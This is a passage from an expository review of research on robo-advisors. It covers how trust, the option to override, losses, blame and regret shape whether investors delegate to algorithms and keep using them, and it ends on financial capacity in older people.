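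Suppose the excess return is 6% and volatility is 20%. If a manager charges 0.75% and leaves the client with an anxiety of 4, the client should invest 0.0525 ÷ (4 × 0.20²), or 33% of their wealth. If a more trusted manager charges 1.5% but lowers anxiety to 2.5, the client should invest 45%. The client's expected gain after fees is 2.0% of wealth with the more trusted manager and 1.7% with the other, even though the more trusted manager's fee is twice as high.

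In the model, the benefit of investing with a manager is proportional to (excess return − fee)² ÷ anxiety. The client therefore prefers the trusted manager, who charges more, only if anxiety with the cheaper manager is at least (5.25 ÷ 4.5)², or 1.36, times as high. In this example it is 1.6 times as high, so the client prefers the trusted manager.

To test the theory, Germann and colleagues needed managers who differed in trustworthiness but not in skill. They first had 114 participants in Mannheim play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the researchers triple it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Participants then saw how much two other players had returned and invested through them. Both players offered the same risky asset, but the one who had returned more charged 1.5%, while the other charged 0.75%.

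People put about 17 percentage points more of their money into the risky asset when they invested through the more trustworthy player. When both players had returned the same amount, people tended to invest more with the cheaper one. In a separate, unpaid question, they were willing to pay the more trustworthy player an average fee of 1.95% for the same investment that the other offered for 0.75%.

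Afterwards, 66 of the 114 participants said they believed, wrongly, that more trustworthy managers could get better returns, though the screen showed identical assets. Among the 36 who knew this was wrong, the gap was still about 14 points. Trust therefore seems to change how much risk people accept, as the theory predicts, but it also leads many of them to expect better returns from the same assets.

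All the managers in this test were human, so it offers only indirect evidence about how an algorithm might affect investors. If people find software less reassuring, a robo-advisor's clients could save on fees but hold too little in stocks. A hybrid service might justify its higher fee by preventing this. In the other Mannheim experiment, however, few people would pay even €1 extra for a human manager. That manager was anonymous and had earned the job through a test score, which does little to build trust.

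### What control costs

People find an algorithm more attractive when they can override it, but their overrides make the decisions worse. The Pisa participants overrode 22% of the active algorithm's decisions and 12% of the passive one's, although a skilled trader would have overridden the passive one more often. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored trading from −1 to +1, where +1 means always following the best strategy. People trading alone averaged 0.02. Those with the active algorithm averaged 0.55 if they could not override it and 0.32 if they could. Overrides therefore removed more than 40% of the algorithm's improvement over trading alone.

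Gaudeul and Giannetti still recommend an override, since it attracts more users and leaves them better off than trading alone. Their figures make the case for this recommendation less clear. Where the algorithm came second, an override raised adoption of the active version from 41% to 50%. Averaged over everyone offered the algorithm, the improvement would be about 0.22 without an override (41% of 0.54) and 0.15 with one (50% of 0.30). The version with an override would need about 73% adoption to match the version without one. This calculation assumes that people who choose the algorithm override it as often as people assigned to it, which may be too pessimistic.

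The Essex results are more encouraging. Automatic execution removed about three-quarters of the shortfall that people had when investing alone, even though investors could override the algorithm every week. Overrides tended to move portfolios further from the advice after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. The Pisa participants had many more chances to interfere because they had a trading round every eight hours.

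It therefore seems that clients can keep the final say and still get most of the gain, provided that the software acts when they do nothing and doesn't constantly invite them to intervene. Most robo-advisors fit that description better than trading apps do. The largest starting sum in these experiments was £50 and the longest experiment lasted ten weeks, so people might be less willing to give up control when their savings are at stake. Gaudeul and Giannetti suggest testing a charge for each override, which would show how much people who insist on control value it.

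## How losses change clients' willingness to stay

Clients who have chosen an algorithm must decide whether to keep it after losing money. Participants in the Essex experiment moved further from their algorithm's advice after bad weeks, but they had started with only £50. Account records show how people react when a service manages their savings.

A client who has lost money can quit, reduce the amount the software manages, or take back control of some decisions. Suppose an account has fallen from $100,000 to $80,000 and its investments then rise or fall by 25%. A client who stays will have $100,000 or $60,000. One who quits and holds cash will have $80,000 either way, and one who moves half of the money into cash will have $90,000 or $70,000. A client who takes over the account and keeps the same funds will do about as well as one who stayed, and will come out ahead only by making better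 choices than the software or saving enough in fees.

The best response to a loss also depends on its cause. If stocks fall by 20%, an account with 60% in stocks will lose about 12% even if the robo-advisor works perfectly, so clients can learn little about the algorithm from that loss. They can learn more from a loss caused by an error, such as buying the wrong fund. Clients may find the two hard to tell apart because both appear as a lower balance. A market loss can still be a good reason to change the plan if clients learn from it that they dislike risk more than they said in the questionnaire.

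### A rule for quitting

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*, set out a model of when a client will quit. It separates three sources of algorithm aversion:

- **Ongoing discomfort:** the client dislikes having software manage the money, whatever it earns.
- **Pessimism:** the client expects the software to earn too little.
- **Uncertainty:** the client has little idea how good the software is, and so reacts strongly to each new result.

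In the simplest version, a client joins, sees one return and decides whether to stay. Let *m* be the gain the client expected at the start and *y* the actual return, both measured relative to what the client could earn elsewhere. Let *w* be the weight the client puts on the initial expectation. The client's new estimate of the gain is *wm* + (1 − *w*)*y*.

If *φ* is the gain needed to make up for the discomfort, the client leaves when the new estimate falls below it:

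*wm* + (1 − *w*)*y* < *φ*

Solving for the return gives the point at which the client quits:

*y* < (*φ* − *wm*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

The weight *w* comes from Bayes' rule and depends on how precise the initial belief is compared with the information in one return. It is 50% if the two are equally precise and 90% if the belief is nine times as precise.

| Client | Discomfort cost (*φ*) | Expected gain (*m*) | Weight on initial belief (*w*) | Leaves if the return is below |
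|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1% | 3% | 50% | −1% |
| Confident | 1% | 3% | 90% | −17% |
| Uncertain and more pessimistic | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| Uncertain and more uncomfortable | 2% | 3% | 50% | 1% |

The uncertain client and the confident one expect the same gain and feel the same discomfort, but only the uncertain one leaves after a return of −5%. A human adviser could therefore keep clients through a bad period without raising their expectations, by making them more certain of the gain they already expect.

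The full model adds a random element because people also quit for reasons unrelated to returns. It lets clients look further ahead, too. This gives uncertain clients a reason to wait, because the software may turn out to be better than it looks.

A more serious simplification is that the client's alternative earns a fixed return. That assumption fits a client who would move to cash, but one who would otherwise hold a similar mix of stocks and bonds would also have lost money in a crash. The crash should therefore barely change that client's opinion of the software.

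### Quitting at Vanguard

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) revised the model and the estimates in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*. Both versions use 2014 to 2018 records from Vanguard's hybrid service, in which software manages the portfolio and a human adviser explains it.

Vanguard matched new clients with advisers according to who was free for the first call and who had room for more clients. This was close to random, so the researchers could compare clients who happened to get different advisers. For each client, they rated the adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so that the client's own departure couldn't affect the rating. They split the advisers into a high-retention half and a low-retention half.

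Clients in the two groups had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns, and their average ages differed by only about a year. The advisers had almost no influence on how the software invested. Differences in quitting must therefore come mainly from how the advisers dealt with their clients.

After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of the others. The 2025 version gives these monthly quitting rates:

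| Client's investment results | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the previous month | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Loss in the previous month | 0.58% | 0.35% |
| Average gain since joining | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Average loss since joining | 0.62% | 0.43% |

After a month with a gain, clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit. The 2023 version also found a 23% difference, using the return of the whole stock market instead of each client's own return.

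A losing month raised quitting by 31% among clients of low-retention advisers but made almost no difference among clients of high-retention advisers. High-retention advisers gave less protection when a client's average return since joining was negative. Quitting was then about 40% higher with a low-retention adviser and 30% higher with a high-retention one.

These relative changes are large, but quitting is rare. Of 10,000 clients with low-retention advisers, about 45 quit after a month with a gain and 58 after a month with a loss.

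The data end in March 2018, so they contain no crash like those of 2008 or 2020. Every client had a human adviser, so the study cannot show how many would have left a service without one. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that advisers may have the same effect when humans also choose the investments. The results are good evidence that advisers can keep clients, but much weaker evidence that they do so by overcoming a dislike of algorithms.

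### What the better advisers did

High-retention advisers spent an average of 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others. Almost all of the difference came from meetings the adviser arranged, most of which were in addition to the regular check-ins the company required.

High-retention advisers also spent more time with clients in good markets, while low-retention advisers spent more in bad ones. Greig and colleagues conclude that reassurance works best before a loss and often comes too late once clients are alarmed. This fits the model, in which confidence built in advance makes a client less sensitive to each return. But Vanguard did not randomly assign some advisers to hold more meetings. Advisers who meet clients more often may also be better at explaining things, and advisers with nervous clients will get more calls in a downturn.

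Clients of low-retention advisers also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401. They logged in disproportionately often when markets were falling, perhaps to see what the software was doing with their money.

More than 95% of clients who left gave a reason. The most common, at 29%, was wanting to manage their own money, and another 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of low-retention advisers were more likely to give reasons like these, while clients of high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. After quitting, clients of low-retention advisers were 50% more likely to keep a self-managed account with the same company.

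Clients who quit because of a bad month probably learned little about the software from that month. Market conditions and the share of a client's portfolio held in stocks explain more than 75% of the variation in clients' monthly returns. A former client who then held a similar mix of funds would have had much the same losses.

### Discomfort, pessimism or uncertainty

The two versions of the study differ on how much experience helps. In the 2023 version, a falling market raised quitting by 73% among newer clients of low-retention advisers. The rise among longer-standing clients was only 11% and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that experienced clients had less left to learn about the algorithm, whichever adviser they had.

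The 2025 version, which uses clients' own returns, supports this conclusion less well. Among clients of low-retention advisers, a losing month raised quitting by 37% for newer clients and by 30% for longer-standing ones. Only longer-standing clients of high-retention advisers seemed untroubled, quitting slightly less often after a loss than after a gain. Experience seems to help mainly clients who also have a high-retention adviser. Even this effect may come partly from selection, because the clients most upset by losses had already left.

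The change matters because the 2023 version used experienced clients to separate discomfort from pessimism. If these clients already know how good the algorithm is, an adviser can't change their expectations and can only reduce quitting by making them more comfortable. High-retention advisers still reduced quitting by 21% in this group, close to the 23% for all clients, so the researchers attributed most of the effect to discomfort. This reasoning is less convincing if many longer-standing clients were still reacting to each loss.

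In the 2025 version, Greig and colleagues assume that every client starts with an accurate expectation of returns, instead of estimating pessimism. Under this assumption, clients of high-retention advisers begin as confident as if they had seen about 20 years of results, compared with 12 years for other advisers' clients. The variance of their initial beliefs is about 40% lower, compared with 90% lower in the 2023 version.

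The researchers also estimate how much clients value the service apart from its returns. This value is positive for both groups, whereas it would be negative if clients felt discomfort on balance. It is higher with a high-retention adviser by the equivalent of an extra 0.3% return a year, which is about the service's fee. By their calculation, moving to such an adviser is worth 9.6% of a client's initial wealth. Around 90% of that comes from this extra value, and little comes from greater confidence.

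These sums are too large to take literally. By the same formula, the whole service would be worth about 83% of the initial wealth of a client with a low-retention adviser, which is hard to believe of a service that mostly holds index funds. The model assumes that so few people leave because they like the service a great deal, but many may not have thought about leaving.

### The crash of 2020

The pandemic crash was a harder test of clients' willingness to stay. Boulu-Reshef and Jones, in *Good old lockdown*, studied the account records of France's leading robo-advisor, whose clients can deposit money, withdraw it or change their risk profile. They date the crash from February 20 to April 7, 2020. France's first lockdown began during that period, on March 17.

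| Month in 2020 | Withdrawals | Amount withdrawn | Unscheduled deposits | Amount of unscheduled deposits | Scheduled monthly deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 74 | €0.9 million | 2,529 | €9.9 million | 4,498 |
| March | 141 | €2.5 million | 3,785 | €10.2 million | 4,721 |
| April | 66 | €0.7 million | 2,963 | €7.3 million | 4,927 |

Withdrawals nearly doubled in March and then fell below their February level. Even in March, clients paid in more than four times as much as they took out. Withdrawals were so rare that Boulu-Reshef and Jones left them out of their statistical analysis.

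Clients were somewhat cautious with their deposits. The average unscheduled deposit fell from €3,933 in February to €2,691 in March and €2,456 in April. The average scheduled deposit barely changed from about €185, but scheduled deposits continued automatically, so this may reflect inertia as much as confidence.

The totals do not show how existing clients alone behaved, because the service was growing quickly and the researchers count opening an account as a deposit. They also count closing an account as a withdrawal, so clients who left cannot be separated from those who withdrew only part of their money. Still, clients clearly did not rush to leave. The French government was protecting jobs and incomes at the time, so fewer clients may have needed their savings than in an ordinary recession.

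In Taiwan, some clients had a good reason to stay. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) compared robo-advisor users with similar investors on the same platform who managed their own portfolios. In the four weeks after February 24, 2020, a robo-advisor user with an average portfolio of $43,208 would have lost $1,599 less than a similar investor without one, or nearly 4% of the portfolio, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024).

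The software did better partly because it moved into less risky funds, while investors on their own traded about as often but kept their level of risk the same. It had no advantage in normal markets. The matching makes the two groups more comparable, but people who chose the robo-advisor may still have differed in ways the researchers could not see. The result does not carry over to services that rebalance to a fixed target, since they buy stocks after a crash. The comparison also did not measure whether smaller losses made clients more willing to stay.

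Ben-David and Sade (2019), in *Robo-Advisor Adoption, Willingness to Pay, and Trust*, offered people the same financial advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, a human, or both. They later extended the paper to cover the pandemic, and found that people were significantly more willing to adopt an adviser at the outbreak than before it. People also cared less about which kind they got, and showed no algorithm aversion. Fear of losses may therefore make people want help of any kind. But the experiment was about taking on an adviser, and people whose existing adviser has just lost them money may feel differently.

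The research firm Dalbar surveyed nearly 500 robo-advisor clients and 500 clients of human advisers in August 2020. ThinkAdvisor reports these results:

| Response | Robo-advisor clients | Clients of human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their adviser during the crisis | 82% | 71% |
| Confidence had increased significantly | 55% | 28% |
| Inclined to keep their adviser | 92% | 82% |

The survey is weak evidence of how clients reacted during the crash. By August, US stocks had recovered, and 90% of the robo clients said their balance was higher thanks to their adviser. Dalbar also surveyed only people who still had an adviser, which excluded anyone who had quit in March. Age may explain some of the gap between the groups. People aged 31 to 45 were the most satisfied, according to Financial Advisor's *Dalbar Study Signals Bright Future For Robos*, and older clients of human advisers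 were relatively dissatisfied.

When Dalbar's respondents went against their adviser's advice, they most often did so by cashing out. Robo clients were generally less likely than other respondents to follow recommendations, except recommendations to invest more.

### When the algorithm picks a bad loan

In peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to strangers through a website, a loss can look more like a machine error because a default can be traced to the person or program that picked the loan. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied 4,374 lenders on a large Chinese platform from January 2015 to June 2016. In April 2015 the platform introduced a free robo-advisor that estimated each loan's chance of default and chose loans to suit the lender's appetite for risk. Lenders could switch it on or off at any time and still pick other loans themselves.

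Lenders who had suffered more defaults were less likely to try the software, although they seemed to need it most. Those with twice as many past defaults had roughly 30% lower odds of using the software in its first month. Ge and colleagues suggest that the defaults had made the whole market look risky to these lenders, so they preferred to rely on their own judgement.

Once the service was running, lenders adjusted how much they used it from month to month. When defaults among the software's loans doubled, its share of a lender's new loans fell by about one percentage point the next month, and when defaults among the loans lenders had picked themselves doubled, the software's share rose by nearly two points. Lenders therefore reacted at least as strongly to their own mistakes as to the software's, which does not suggest that they were especially intolerant of its errors.

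Lenders reacted to the number of defaults in the latest month but not in earlier months, and they did not clearly react to their returns. One month's defaults are a poor way to judge an algorithm, because some loans will default even if it chooses well. Suppose it picks 100 loans, each with an independent 5% chance of default. On average, five will default, but about one time in eight, bad luck alone will lead to eight or more defaults, and a lender who cuts back then is reacting to that luck.

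Lenders who adjusted their use of the software more also tended to earn lower returns. Ge and colleagues matched lenders from the 20% whose use varied most with similar lenders from the 20% whose use varied least. Those whose use varied most earned about 4.2% on their completed loans, compared with 4.9% for the others. The comparison covers only 134 people, and the lenders who adjusted more had more experience on the platform. A stricter match with 59 people also found lower returns among those who adjusted more.

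The researchers conclude that it seems better to let the algorithm do the work. But lenders who used the software for a larger share of their loans had somewhat lower returns, other things equal, so the evidence against constantly changing the amount delegated is stronger than the evidence for delegating more.

Being able to reduce the software's share after a bad month may also keep some lenders from switching it off for good, a benefit that these returns do not capture.

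### When people have something to lose

People may also become warier of an algorithm because a loss is possible, even before one happens. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In an experiment with 200 students at Ostfalia, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) tested how loss aversion affects the choice between an algorithm and a human expert (*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*).

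The students first earned money by completing 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then made an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3, so everyone ended with either €2 or €5. In both groups, the algorithm gave a 70% chance of the better result and the human expert 60%, so choosing the algorithm was worth an extra 30 cents on average.

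Bizer and colleagues found that 23% of the students who faced a loss chose the human expert over the better algorithm, compared with 9% of those who could gain, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They had expected the threat of a loss to make the algorithm more popular. A loss is usually estimated to count about twice as much as a gain, so the algorithm's advantage should have felt like 60 cents to students who could lose money.

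The researchers' explanation is that a possible loss makes the decision feel more serious, and earlier Ostfalia experiments had found more algorithm aversion in serious decisions. Other evidence is mixed. The researchers cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which gains and losses had different effects on trust in human advice but not on trust in computer advice.

Even when they faced a possible loss, 77% of the students chose the algorithm. They chose only once, before seeing any result, so the experiment shows how people decide whether to delegate, not whether to stay. Advertising protection against losses might put off some of a robo-advisor's new clients, but never mentioning losses would leave them unprepared for the first bad month. Vanguard's records suggest that preparing clients matters more for keeping them.

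## Blame and regret after a financial loss

Two clients who lose the same amount can feel quite differently about it, depending on who they think made the decision. A client who blames the adviser has a reason to leave, while one who would have to blame themselves may keep a bad investment to avoid admitting a mistake.

### Disappointment, regret and blame

People feel disappointment when a choice turns out worse than they expected, and regret when it turns out worse than another choice would have. Miller and co-authors define blame as directing the bad feelings from an unwelcome event at someone associated with it, who need not have caused it.

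Suppose an investor expects to gain 200 but loses 1,000, while an investment they rejected gains 500. Their disappointment reflects the gap of 1,200 between the result they expected and the one they got, and their regret reflects the gap of 1,500 between their result and that of the rejected investment.

Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, treats regret as part of what an outcome is worth to someone. A simple version, with a term added for responsibility, is:

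Cost of regret = regret weight × responsibility × (result of the rejected option − actual result)

The regret weight measures how much the person minds each unit of the gap, and responsibility runs from 0 to 1. In an illustrative case with a weight of 0.5, if the investor feels fully responsible for the choice, the regret feels like losing a further 750, so the loss feels as bad as losing 1,750. If an adviser made the choice and the investor feels 40% responsible, the regret feels like losing only a further 300.

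Delegating spares this investor 450 of regret if the investment does badly. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, delegating is worth 90 in advance, even if the adviser has no skill. But an investor who delegates can take less pride in a good result.

Delegation does not always reduce regret, though. An investor who would have picked the winner without help may regret delegating. That decision was entirely their own, so the regret again amounts to 750. The theory therefore does not determine whether using a robo-advisor makes losses easier to bear, because that depends on which decision the client thinks about afterwards.

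### Blaming the fund manager

Investors tend to keep losing stocks but sell losing funds. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2016) argue in *Looking for Someone to Blame* that this is because investors can blame a fund's manager for the loss.

In a 2013 draft, Chang and colleagues examined 128,829 accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. They looked only at months in which an investor sold something, to be sure the investor was paying attention. The table gives the chance that the investor sold some or all of a holding.

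| Holding | If it had lost money | If it had gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks, all investors | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Stock funds, all investors | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Stocks, investors who held both | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Stock funds, investors who held both | 23.2% | 18.4% |

Investors show the usual disposition effect with stocks and the reverse with funds. The last two rows cover people who held stocks and funds at the same time, so the difference can't come only from different kinds of people buying each.

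Chang and colleagues explain the pattern with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. After a loss, an investor believes both "I bought this for a good reason" and "it has lost money". With a stock, the easiest way to reduce the discomfort is to treat the fall as temporary and keep the stock. With a fund, the investor can blame the manager, sell, and still believe that buying it was reasonable.

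Similarly, professional fund managers tend to keep losing stocks they chose themselves but sell losing stocks they inherited from a previous manager, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite.

Index funds are an important test of whether blame affects selling, because their managers make few decisions and are hard to blame. Investors were about equally likely to sell index funds after gains and losses. However, the sample was small, and in the main test the difference from other funds was only marginally significant. Robo-advisors mostly hold index funds, so their clients might react as index-fund investors do, or they might blame the software that chose the mix of funds.

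Investors also have a sensible reason to sell a losing fund, since the loss may be a sign of a bad manager. To separate blame from learning about the manager, Chang and colleagues ran a 12-week trading game with 520 students at the University of Southern California. Each student had an imaginary $100,000 to invest in either 30 well-known stocks or 30 actively managed funds, and performance counted for 5% of their course grade.

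Everyone gave a reason for each purchase. The website reminded some students of their reasons when they went to sell, which should make a loss more uncomfortable. For some of the fund traders, the website also replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire", and linked to the managers' biographies.

The reminders had opposite effects on the two groups. Students trading stocks were 4 percentage points more likely to sell losers than winners without reminders, but 12 points more likely to sell winners with them. Students trading funds were 5 points more likely to sell losers without reminders and 26 points more likely with them. The "hire" and "fire" labels had a similar effect, raising the gap from 6 points to 27.

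The reminders are better evidence for blame than the "fire" label. They contained nothing the students didn't already know, and it is hard to see how learning could push stock and fund traders in opposite directions. The label is weaker evidence because the word "fire" itself suggests punishing poor performance. In both cases, Chang and colleagues inferred blame from what students sold.

Protecting one's self-image may also make it harder to learn from a loss. In a survey after the game, fund traders who had seen the reminders reported learning much less if they had lost money overall than if they had made a profit.

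### Paying someone else to choose

People might delegate a financial decision solely to have someone to blame if it goes badly. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer tested this with 589 people in the UK in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2026). In the simplest task, participants chose between two lotteries that were identical except that one paid more if a coin landed heads and the other if it landed tails. They could choose for themselves or pay to use an earlier participant's choice. The fee was 10 pence or £1, depending on the group, and was due only if the computer picked that set of tasks for payment.

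Almost half of the participants delegated, even though skill could not help with this task and paying the fee had no financial benefit. When participants could not see what earlier participants had earned, the higher fee of £1 reduced delegation by about 17 percentage points, but many were still willing to pay it.

Laziness does not explain much of this. In a follow-up, 200 participants made their own choice before deciding whether to replace it, and delegation fell by only about seven points, a drop that could be due to chance. Confusion is also an unlikely explanation, since people who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try behaved much like the rest.

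Freer and colleagues attribute the result to blame shifting, which means delegating, or judging afterwards, in a way that puts responsibility for a bad result on someone else. They also use the term for any wish to avoid making a decision. This broader meaning seems safer, because it is hard to blame a stranger for picking heads. Participants could delegate only to other people, so the experiment doesn't show whether software would serve the same purpose.

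### Professionals and algorithms in Sweden

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, offered people an algorithm to delegate to. In early 2019 they recruited 408 finance professionals and 550 members of the working public through Sweden's statistics agency. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to split 100 kronor (about $11) between two or five assets, whose returns depended on a coin toss.

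Members of the public could then replace their own decisions with those of a professional paid a flat fee, a professional who earned whatever the client earned, or an algorithm. Each person was offered only one of these options, chosen at random.

| Option offered | Share who delegated | Effect of greater trust | Effect of a stronger tendency to shift blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional on a flat fee | 17% | +7 points | +6 points |
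| Professional paid the same as the client | 26% | +12 points | +3 points (not significant) |
| Algorithm | 38% | +17 points | +5 points (not significant) |

The last two columns give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a typical difference between people. Trust mattered in all three groups. The tendency to shift blame raised delegation by 4.5 points across the whole sample, but when each group was tested separately, the effect was statistically significant only for the professional on a flat fee.

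In *Robo-advisers are easy to blame*, Klement, a former wealth manager, speculates that the algorithm is popular because people can blame it without the conflict that comes from blaming another person. The Swedish data give this explanation little support. If it were right, the tendency to shift blame should matter most in the algorithm group. Its effect there was no larger than in the group with the flat-fee professional, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

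Another, simpler explanation is that participants were told the algorithm would maximize their expected profit at the level of risk they chose, which no human professional could credibly promise.

The experiment also could not measure whom people blame after a loss, because nobody could end up with less than the original 100 kronor. Holzmeister and colleagues instead measured blame shifting with two survey questions about people's general habits, and their results concern who delegates.

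### A robo-advisor called Charles

Participants in the Munich experiments saw some of their investments lose value. In *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2021) had 195 people trade six assets over ten rounds. Each price rose by 6% or fell by 5% every round. The best asset had a 60% chance of rising and the worst had a 40% chance, but participants did not know which was which. The asset that had risen most was the most likely to be the best, so the most profitable strategy was to hold the one with the highest price.

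About half of the participants could ask for advice from Charles, a chatbot that had a human picture, made small talk and called itself "I". It always advised them to buy the asset with the highest price and sell any others.

Participants without Charles sold 14% of the losing units they could have sold and 20% of the winning ones. Participants with Charles sold 23% of the losing units and 16% of the winning ones. Only the increase in selling losers was statistically significant. Participants with Charles earned an average of €7.57, compared with €7.40 for the others.

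Back and colleagues think Charles helped in two ways, by giving good advice and by giving people someone to hold responsible. Their evidence for the second is participants' ratings of how social Charles seemed. Participants who gave higher ratings showed less of the disposition effect, even when the analysis controlled for how often they asked for advice. But the ratings included words such as "helpful", "intelligent" and "informative", so they may partly measure how good people thought the advice was. Participants with Charles also reported about as much regret after price falls as those without it.

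A second experiment, with 259 people, tested the human-like design more directly. Half used Charles, and half got the same advice by pressing a button.

| | Charles | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own accountability for results | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Average number of requests for advice | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Participants who never asked for advice | 32% | 12% |
| Disposition effect (from −1 to 1) | −0.02 | −0.03 |

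Participants with Charles felt slightly less accountable for their results (p = 0.039). They also asked for advice less often. Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser feels more like giving up control. They believe the two effects offset each other, which would explain why the groups traded almost identically.

Another result casts doubt on the role of blame. Among people who never asked for advice, the disposition effect was about the same with Charles (0.10) as with the button (0.09), although people still found Charles more social. Seeing a human-like figure was apparently not enough to help them sell losing assets, which is reasonable, since it is hard to blame an adviser one has not consulted. The comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only 56 people, who chose not to ask.

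Two experiments suggest that giving software a name and a face can make its users feel slightly less responsible. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results cannot show how software compares with a person.

### Betrayal by a person or a program

Clients can lose money through bad luck, poor advice or a breach of trust, such as when an adviser recommends a bad fund because it pays the adviser a high commission. Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of such breaches. Someone with it might accept a 10% chance of losing money in the market but refuse a 10% chance of losing the same amount to a dishonest adviser.

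*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) compared human and algorithmic advisers that posed the same risk of betrayal in an experimental market. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human, and those who were unwilling to take the human's advice earned 20% less as a result. The study found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm and no resulting loss of earnings.

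The prospect of betrayal seems to bother people less when it involves an algorithm rather than a person, probably because they don't think of a program as having motives. This makes them more willing to take useful advice, but they may also forget to check whether the firm behind the program favours its own products.

The result concerns the decision to delegate, so it does not show how people feel after losing money. But if people do not see software's actions as disloyal, blaming it may bring them less relief.

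### Trusting an adviser again after a loss

LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors* describes a 2019 survey by Packin that collected 800 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Respondents imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings on the recommendation of a reputable stockbroker or a reputable automated adviser. They rated their confidence in the recommendation, then learned that it had led to a significant loss and rated how comfortable they would be trusting the same adviser again.

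Respondents preferred the algorithm both before and after the loss, across demographic groups, but this does not show that the loss damaged trust in the algorithm less. Suppose trust in the algorithm falls from 4.2 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while trust in the broker falls from 3.5 to 3.0. Respondents would still trust the algorithm more, even though their trust in it had fallen twice as much. The loss was also hypothetical, and people may be less forgiving of a real one.

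Germann and Merkle's Mannheim experiment is better evidence because participants' pay depended on the results. There too, errors reduced support for the algorithm no more than for the human manager. Together with Packin's survey, this suggests that people do not generally punish an algorithm more than a person for a bad investment.

Whether clients keep using an adviser after a loss doesn't show whether they blame it. A client may blame the software but keep using it because it is cheap, or accept that the loss was bad luck and leave anyway. Records of clients who quit after losses therefore don't establish that they blamed the adviser. To measure blame properly, an experiment would have to give people the same advice and the same real loss, changing only whether a person or a program gave the advice. Participants would then report how much they blamed the adviser, the firm and themselves,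 and choose an adviser for the next round.

### Is an algorithm a good scapegoat?

One view is that an algorithm is easy to blame for a loss, because it cannot object or take offence. The opposing view is that clients can blame only themselves, because they chose the software, answered its questionnaire and accepted its plan, and no other person made a decision.

The second view gets some support from how closely software follows instructions. In the Swedish experiment, the algorithm took exactly the risk a client requested, while the professionals' portfolios varied widely. A quarter of their portfolios for clients who requested the second-lowest of four risk levels were riskier than half of those for clients who requested the next level up. A client who chose the algorithm's risk level therefore has less reason to complain than one whose professional took too much risk.

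The behaviour of index-fund investors also fits this view, as does the slightly greater accountability people felt when their advice came from a button, but both are indirect evidence. An index fund is not a robo-advisor, and a 0.3-point gap between two kinds of software is only weak evidence about the difference between software and people.

Clients can probably shift less blame onto plain software than onto a human adviser, though a human-like design may let them shift slightly more. But robo-advisor clients still seem to have others to blame. They can blame the company that owns the software for a bad product or misleading advertising, whether or not the company is legally liable. Many services also have human advisers, whom clients may blame even for trades that the software made.

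Clients might not be better off with an easier scapegoat. Blame can help someone sell a bad fund they would otherwise keep for years. But if a client's diversified portfolio has fallen with the market, blame could give them an excuse to sell at a low price without asking whether the portfolio was too risky from the start.

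## Automated money management for older people with declining financial capacity

Some older people gradually lose the ability to judge financial decisions for themselves, including whether an adviser is to blame or whether to quit a robo-advisor. Financial capacity, the ability to manage one's own money in line with one's interests, can start to decline years before a doctor diagnoses dementia.

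### Measuring financial capacity

Clinicians can test a person's financial abilities or ask about them. The Financial Capacity Instrument tests seven areas, including basic money skills, financial concepts and bank statements. The review *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living* describes three studies that used it. In all three, people with mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline that doesn't yet prevent independent living, scored worse overall than healthy people.

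On the Current Financial Capacity Form, an older person or someone who knows them well rates whether the older person can perform each of 18 financial skills alone, with help or not at all. *Let Us Talk Money*, a review of such scales, reports that repeated ratings are almost perfectly consistent for healthy people (a correlation of 0.99) but less consistent for people with Alzheimer's disease (0.71).

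*Cognitive, Emotional, and Daily Functioning Domains Involved in Decision-Making* reports on research that tested people with mild cognitive impairment every year for six years. They gradually lost basic money skills and knowledge of their own assets, but the most notable decline was in financial judgement. This is a problem for automation because software can easily pay the electricity bill, but turning down a plausible fraudster takes judgement.

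### Credit mistakes by age

Small financial mistakes become more common well before most people have any impairment. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) compared American borrowers of different ages on ten measures, such as mortgage rates and credit card late fees. Middle-aged borrowers did best on all ten. Performance peaked at about age 53 on average, and between 46 and 62 on individual measures.

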